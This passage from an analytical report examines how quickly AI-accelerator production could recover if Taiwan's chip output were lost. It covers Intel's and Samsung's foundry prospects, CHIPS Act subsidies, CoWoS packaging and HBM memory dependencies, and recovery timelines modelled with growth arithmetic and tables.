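Intel wants the capacity for itself, though. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) reports that $6.3 billion of its foundry division's $6.7 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from other parts of Intel, so outside customers accounted for about 6%. The division lost $1.9 billion that quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Tan's immediate priority is to make more Xeon server processors, because customers want more than Intel can supply.

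*Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan put the 18A yield at 70% on 18 November 2026 but did not say which kind of yield he meant. He may have meant functional yield, the share of dies that work at all, or parametric yield, the share that also meet their speed and power targets. Both were low and unpredictable when he took over in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers*.

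TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed a more optimistic July rumour that the investment bank KeyBanc had reported a yield of 85% and foundry orders from AMD, Nvidia and OpenAI. The 85% could be a different measure, but the claim about orders was at best premature. Intel announced no major foundry customer with its October results, and in November Tan said it had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. Shilov also cautioned that more consistent yields from wafer to wafer don't mean Intel has reached its target for defects.

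That first customer, which Intel hasn't named, will use 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. Intel began risk production of 18A-P in June, which means making wafers before it has fully qualified the process. The order might not be for an AI chip, and its size is unknown. It is still a real change from December 2025, when the analyst Daniel Newman called 18A "an internal node for now" (quoted in Newsio's *Inside Intel's new Arizona fab*, 2025).

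Intel plans risk production on 14A for its own products in the second half of 2027 and high volume in 2028. Its Ohio site is too far off to help in a crisis this decade. Intel originally expected to make chips there in 2025, but now plans to finish building the first fab in 2030 and the second in 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31*. Some of the delay was a choice, because Intel adjusts the schedule to customer demand, as Vugrincic (2026) explains in *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*, but it would still take years to reverse.

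### Rapidus and Terafab

Rapidus was founded in 2022, with backing from the Japanese government and large Japanese companies, to make 2 nm chips with IBM technology. It started a pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, in April 2025, announced working 2 nm transistors that July, and plans volume production for 2027. Rapidus has never run a fab at volume, and it is trying to skip earlier nodes and start at the leading edge. Miao found that such leapfrogging is rare, which is a good reason to doubt the schedule. Even if Rapidus meets it, substantial output would not come until 2028 or 2029, because Wei allows one to two years for ramping up. In a crisis, the staff and machines in Chitose might be more valuable than the plant's first wafers.

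Terafab is an enormous chip complex that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas with Intel's help, probably using Intel's 14A process. A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects the project to take five to ten years. On that timeline, it would do little to replace Taiwan's chip output if that were lost in the next few years.

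### Why subsidies brought fabs but few customers

The United States provided about $50 billion for semiconductor factories and related investment through the CHIPS Act of August 2022 to create alternatives to Taiwan. TSMC expanded its plans in Arizona, Intel promised more fabs there and up to $100 billion for Ohio, and Samsung pledged $45 billion for Taylor, Texas.

The grants lowered the cost of building a fab, but they gave Apple and Nvidia no reason to buy chips from it. Industry executives told Mickle that American-made chips cost over 25% more, and many buyers doubted that Intel or Samsung could catch up with TSMC. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and US national intelligence warned the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm in a classified briefing that China might move against Taiwan in 2027. The companies still placed no significant new orders for American chips. A supply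 chain that could survive a war would greatly benefit the whole industry, but a company that paid for it alone would have higher costs than its rivals every year unless war broke out.

Intel and Samsung then lost a combined $2.3 billion in government grants because they had too few customers. Having customers was one of the conditions in their contracts. Samsung's maximum award fell from $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion, so Intel's share of the cut was about $0.65 billion. In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the company in exchange for the $8.9 billion it was still due, which it could then collect without meeting the grants' financial benchmarks. The deal kept Intel's factories funded but gave outside chip designers no new reason to use them.

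According to Villpress, a technology site, Intel will find it hard to sell a node without available capacity, but keeping fabs idle until customers arrive is ruinously expensive. TSMC can usually get several large customers to commit before it expands. Tariff threats did more than grants to move orders, but many of those orders went to TSMC's plants in Arizona. Moving orders there helps in a blockade but does much less to create a second company that can develop new nodes without Taiwan.

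Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who ran the programme, said the new plants would give the United States capacity for a fifth of the world's advanced chips by 2030. In 2024 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that the country would have 28% of advanced logic capacity by 2032. The industry association SEMI now expects the United States to have only 10% of world chip production in 2030, about the same as in 2020, even though its capacity will grow by half. SEMI's projection covers all chips, including memory and chips made on older nodes, so it doesn't contradict the other two.

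The delays are better evidence of how much capacity to expect by 2030. Intel's Ohio site will add almost nothing by then, Samsung's Taylor plant will be only a few years into production, and Lien expects less than 15% of TSMC's advanced output to come from the United States in 2029. A fifth of advanced capacity by 2030 is still possible if Intel's lines for its own processors count, but it looks unlikely if the total includes only capacity that Nvidia or Google could use.

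### If TSMC were no longer an option

Optimists can fairly reply that customers stay away from Samsung and Intel because they can still buy from TSMC, so today's orders are weak evidence of what would happen without it. Newman said Intel lacked customers because companies had invested too heavily in TSMC to switch yet. If Taiwan were lost, those investments would be worth far less, and chip designers around the world would want wafers even from a foundry with mediocre yields. Buyers would pay in advance, and governments would probably cover the remaining cost.

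Recent events partly support this. Musk went to Samsung because of concern about an attack on Taiwan, according to people familiar with the deal. Intel signed its first 18A customer during what Tan called one of the industry's worst supply shortages, so scarcity does push customers towards TSMC's rivals. But the shift has taken a long time, and yield problems also contributed to the halt at Taylor.

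If Taiwan's output were lost, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus would immediately have enough orders, but customers would still have to adapt their chip designs to those companies' manufacturing processes. Nvidia would probably have to start at the layout stage, and Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom would need help from the same Samsung and Intel engineers at the same time. Governments could give AI chips priority, although phone and car makers would lobby hard against it.

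Yields would improve with practice, and faster if the plants processed more wafers. Tan said in May 2026 that 18A yields were rising by 7% to 8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). That pace can't continue for long, but another year of progress before a crisis could matter more than another building. If Intel's 70% yield applies to small dies, its 30,000 wafers a month would give about 110,000 working full-size accelerator dies under the simple model. If the small-die yield rose to 90%, the same wafers would give around 840,000.

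Intel couldn't use all those wafers for AI accelerators, because it would need some for its own server processors. AI servers need ordinary processors as well as accelerators, and AMD, Intel's main competitor in server processors, depends on TSMC. Losing Taiwan's output would therefore increase demand for Intel's Xeon processors while Nvidia also sought capacity on the same production lines. The easiest way to supply both would be to equip the idle part of Fab 52, provided that Intel can get the machines.

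## Packaging, memory and the arithmetic of recovery

Extra wafers from Phoenix, Samsung or Intel must be packaged with memory before they become AI accelerators, and most of the plants that can do this are in Taiwan. If Taiwan were lost today, packaging would probably limit the supply of finished accelerators for most of the recovery. On rough assumptions based on recent growth rates, output would regain its old level after about five years. Catching up to where output would have been without the disruption could take more than twice as long.

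### How CoWoS joins the parts

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. TSMC first makes the interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring, and places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on it while it is still a whole wafer. TSMC then cuts the wafer into units and mounts each one on a substrate, a small board with contacts large enough to connect to a server.

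Accelerators need an interposer because they have too many connections for an ordinary circuit board. Each stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048 data lines, twice as many as HBM3E. Without that memory, the processor could hold only a tiny part of a large AI model. Because it needed an interposer, Nvidia's first Arizona-made chip had to go to Taiwan for packaging, as many of the fab's chips still did in April 2026, according to Nellis and Cherney of Reuters.

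Designers can avoid the interposer by using ordinary graphics memory, which sits on the circuit board. Chips built this way are much slower at tasks that depend on memory speed, including generating text with a large model, but they would be of some use in an emergency.

Packages are also getting larger. At its April symposium, TSMC (2026) said it was producing 5.5-reticle packages. A reticle is roughly the area of one of Nvidia's largest dies. A 14-reticle version due in 2028 will hold about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. One faulty package can waste all of these, so yield matters even more here than in the fab. TSMC's CoWoS yield is above 98%, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026). A new plant with an 80% yield would throw away a fifth of the dies and memory it received, when both were scarce.

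### Where the capacity is

TSMC could have CoWoS capacity for 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, and its partners could add 50,000 to 60,000, according to an estimate in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). All 11 packaging plants that TSMC operates are in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Several of its partners are Taiwanese too, including ASE, the largest packaging contractor.

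Even this is not enough. In September 2026 TSMC was short of CoWoS, 3 nm and 2 nm capacity at the same time (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). It is responding mostly by building more in Taiwan. Market talk puts its CoWoS output at 200,000 or more wafers a month in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), and a digest of Taiwanese reporting gives a target of 260,000 by 2028 (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*). Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, is to get two more packaging plants (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*).

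### Packaging plants outside Taiwan

Amkor, an American packaging contractor, has the most definite plans. It broke ground in Peoria, Arizona, in October 2025 and expects to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to its announcement, carried by 3D InCites (2025). According to MarketBeat, Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, said the building would handle about 25,000 wafers a month at full scale. NIST's *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)*, a US government page on the project's subsidy, gives only 14,500, probably because it describes an earlier, smaller plan.

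Amkor's Arizona site should bring in a little revenue in 2028 and more in 2029, and have its full effect only in 2030, according to Statementdog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a record of an Amkor earnings call. Customers have already committed to more than the first building can hold, so Amkor is adding a second with 60,000 square metres of cleanroom, compared with 33,000 in the first (Amkor, 2026). If capacity rises in proportion to floor space, the second building would add about 45,000 wafers a month. Amkor expects to complete it at the end of 2029, according to Pulse 2.0's *Amkor Technology Expands Arizona Advanced Packaging Investment To $12 Billion*. Some of this space will go to phone chips, since Apple is one of the main customers.

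TSMC has started building its own packaging plant in Phoenix. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, told Nellis and Cherney that the plant would have CoWoS "before 2029". In a December 2026 statement, TSMC gave no date and named no products for the plant, according to GeekRadar.

The two Arizona projects may depend on each other. In August 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC would do the chip-on-wafer step in Phoenix and leave the substrate step to Amkor. If so, Amkor's plant might not be able to finish a CoWoS accelerator on its own in 2028. Zhang said in April that the companies were still discussing what Amkor could offer.

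At the end of 2028, TSMC would have packaging capacity for about 260,000 wafers a month in Taiwan, so Amkor's first building would account for less than 10% of the combined capacity even if it were already full. The world will remain about as dependent on Taiwan for packaging as it is now until TSMC's Phoenix plant or Amkor's second building is running.

Intel and Samsung already do advanced packaging outside Taiwan. Intel's method, EMIB, places small silicon bridges in the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies, so it doesn't need a large interposer. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Intel is offering a version called EMIB-T for the AI chips that Google and Amazon design. The business is still small, and Intel's foundry division received $307 million from outside customers in 2025, mostly for advanced packaging, according to Tom's Hardware, and about $400 million in the third quarter of 2026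 alone. Samsung can make the processor, the memory and the package in South Korea, a combination that no other company offers, but it is unclear how many large accelerators it could package.

### Could an accelerator switch from CoWoS?

Nvidia could most easily move a CoWoS accelerator to a packaging plant that also uses an interposer, such as one of Amkor's. Engineers would have to redo the interposer's wiring to follow the new plant's design rules and check that the package didn't warp or overheat. Moving to EMIB would be harder because the substrate would be different and the contacts on the processor might have to move, which would require new masks for the processor's top layers.

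Either change would probably take between several months and a year and a half. If Nvidia were porting the processor to Samsung or Intel anyway, it could redesign the package at the same time and lose little time. The delay would matter most for accelerators using Arizona dies, because those dies are available now. An Arizona die packaged by Amkor in South Korea with Korean memory could still become the first accelerator made wholly outside Taiwan, perhaps within a year of the cut-off.

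### Packaging plants are quicker to build than fabs

Amkor expects its packaging plant to take about 27 months from groundbreaking to production, while TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three years. TrendForce notes that CoWoS equipment is cheaper and easier to get than fab equipment because CoWoS doesn't need EUV machines, which cost over $150 million each. In July 2026, Chen put the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more.

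Taiwan's record suggests that packaging capacity can grow very fast. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* estimates TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2023 at only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month, so it has roughly doubled each year since. TSMC saved time by converting an old display factory in Tainan, which Tom's Hardware expects to exceed 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. Other countries also have empty factories but lack TSMC's packaging engineers.

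Permits and planning can use up much of the advantage. TSMC announced its first American packaging investments in March 2025 and was still applying for a permit in January 2026. An emergency programme could probably remove most of that delay.

### Memory depends on Taiwan too

SK hynix had 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea. Micron, an American company, makes memory dies for HBM in Japan and Taiwan and has done much of the stacking in Taichung, so it would lose part of its output immediately.

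A stack of HBM also contains a base die, the bottom layer, which passes data between the memory above it and the processor. Up to HBM3E, memory companies made base dies on their own production lines. With HBM4 that changed:

- **SK hynix** uses base dies that TSMC makes on a 12 nm-class process, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). They almost certainly come from Taiwan, because TSMC's only other running plant for that generation is in mainland China.
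- **Samsung** makes its own on its 4 nm process.
- **Micron** makes its own for HBM4 but plans to switch to TSMC for the next version, HBM4E, as TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025) reported. It is aiming for production in 2027.

Most memory in use doesn't yet have this problem. Analysts cited by SK hynix expected HBM3E to make up about two-thirds of HBM shipments in 2026. By 2028, though, an accelerator assembled in Arizona with Korean-made memory could still need a part from Taiwan in every memory stack.

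Replacing the base dies would be easier than replacing the processors, because a 12 nm-class process doesn't need EUV. TSMC's Dresden fab will offer that process, but it is still under construction and intended for car and industrial chips. SK hynix is reportedly considering Intel for some HBM4E base dies, but said parts of the report were untrue. SK hynix could also make more HBM3E, though Nvidia would have to redesign any accelerator designed for HBM4.

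South Korea would be a much bigger loss. A blockade limited to Taiwan would leave Korean ports open, and HBM is small and valuable enough to send by air. Energy would be the greater difficulty, since South Korea imports nearly all its fuel and many tankers pass through the South China Sea. Those tankers could take a longer route, so HBM output would probably continue at a higher cost.

A wider war could be far worse. The United States has bases in South Korea, and North Korea might use the crisis to attack. China could also pressure Samsung and SK hynix through the large memory plants they run there. If Korean output stopped, the world would lose over 80% of its HBM, along with Samsung's foundry and packaging lines and Amkor's Korean plants, all of which it would need to help replace TSMC's output.

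### The scarcest input sets the limit

An accelerator needs processor dies, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits output. If the world had half the wafers it needed and a tenth of the packaging, it could finish only a tenth of the accelerators, and the remaining wafers would sit unused until more packaging was available.

About ten 5.5-reticle packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. If they are as densely filled as the 14-reticle design, together they hold about 40 large processor dies, roughly what one leading-edge wafer yields when a line is running well. Packaging the processors from one wafer therefore takes about one wafer of CoWoS capacity.

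TSMC's first Arizona fab makes low tens of thousands of wafers a month, while TSMC and its partners can package nearly 200,000. If the fab made only AI accelerators, about 10% of the world's supply of accelerator wafers might survive the loss of Taiwan. The packaging estimate is more of a guess. If Intel, Samsung and Amkor's Korean plants could together handle 10,000 wafers of large accelerators a month, about 5% of packaging capacity would survive. About 80% of the memory supply would survive, provided that South Korea is safe and most HBM is still HBM3E.

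### How long the growth would take

Suppose 10% of output survives and capacity outside Taiwan doubles every year. Output returns to the pre-disruption level after ln(10)/ln(2), or 3.3 years. If output would have grown by 50% a year without the disruption, catching up with that trend takes ln(10)/ln(2/1.5), or 8 years, because the ratio of actual output to trend output rises only by a factor of 2/1.5 each year.

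An initial stall, while engineers port designs and wait for machines, lengthens both. A one-year stall adds one year to the first figure but 2.4 years to the second, because the trend keeps rising in the meantime.

More realistic figures give a slower recovery. Suppose that wafers and packaging both stall for a year, after which packaging capacity doubles annually, as TSMC's did from 2023 to 2026, and wafer capacity grows by 70% a year. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to expand its 2 nm and A16 capacity at that 70% rate through 2028. Capacity at Arizona's first fab is growing slightly faster, rising 1.8-fold in 2026. The table gives each year's level as a percentage of output just before the loss.

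| Years after the loss | Wafers | Packaging | Finished accelerators | Output without the disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 150% |
| 2 | 17% | 10% | 10% | 225% |
| 3 | 29% | 20% | 20% | 338% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 40% | 506% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% | 80% | 759% |
| 6 | 142% | 160% | 142% | 1,139% |

Packaging limits output for the first five years, and output regains its old level after 5.3 years. Memory would not limit output before the fifth year even if the surviving HBM makers added no capacity. Even if the loss of HBM4 base dies left only Samsung's third of the market, packaging would take almost four years to catch up with the memory supply, which should be long enough for SK hynix to find another source of base dies.

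Doubling packaging every year is ambitious, since it would require about 76,000 wafers a month outside Taiwan in the fourth year. Amkor's first building would supply a third of that at full scale. The rest would have to come from Amkor's second building, TSMC's Phoenix plant, Intel, Samsung and plants that nobody has planned yet.

But the supply of working processor dies could grow by more than 70% a year, because better yields at Intel and Samsung would add to it.

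### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the packaging figures and changes one assumption at a time. "Growth" is the yearly growth of the scarcest input after the stall.

| Case | Years to the old level | Years to the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 5% survives, one-year stall, growth 100%, trend 50% | 5.3 | 12.8 |
| 2% survives | 6.6 | 16.0 |
| 10% survives | 4.3 | 10.4 |
| No stall | 4.3 | 10.4 |
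| Two-year stall | 6.3 | 15.2 |
| Growth 70% | 6.6 | 28 |
| Growth 150% | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Trend 30% | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| Trend 80% | 5.3 | 35 |

No single assumption matters most for how long output takes to return to its old level. Each change moves the answer by about a year, and the range of four to seven years is fairly stable. Even halving the surviving share, which takes up so much of the public argument about Taiwan, adds only one more doubling, or one year in this example.

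The time to reach the trend depends mostly on how much faster the replacement capacity grows than the old industry would have. If wafers kept growing at only 70%, they would become the scarcest input after the fifth year, and the time to reach the trend would lengthen to about 23 years.

The growth trend is quite uncertain. TSMC expects its shipments of wafers for AI accelerators to rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 82% a year. Its reported plans would raise CoWoS capacity from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 in 2028, or only about 41% a year.

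The longest figures are probably too high. Without the disruption, growth of 50% a year for 12.8 years would multiply AI chip output by about 180, and shortages of electricity or money would probably slow that growth well before then. If it fell to 20% a year after the third year, the recovery in the first row would reach the trend in about 8.5 years instead of 12.8.
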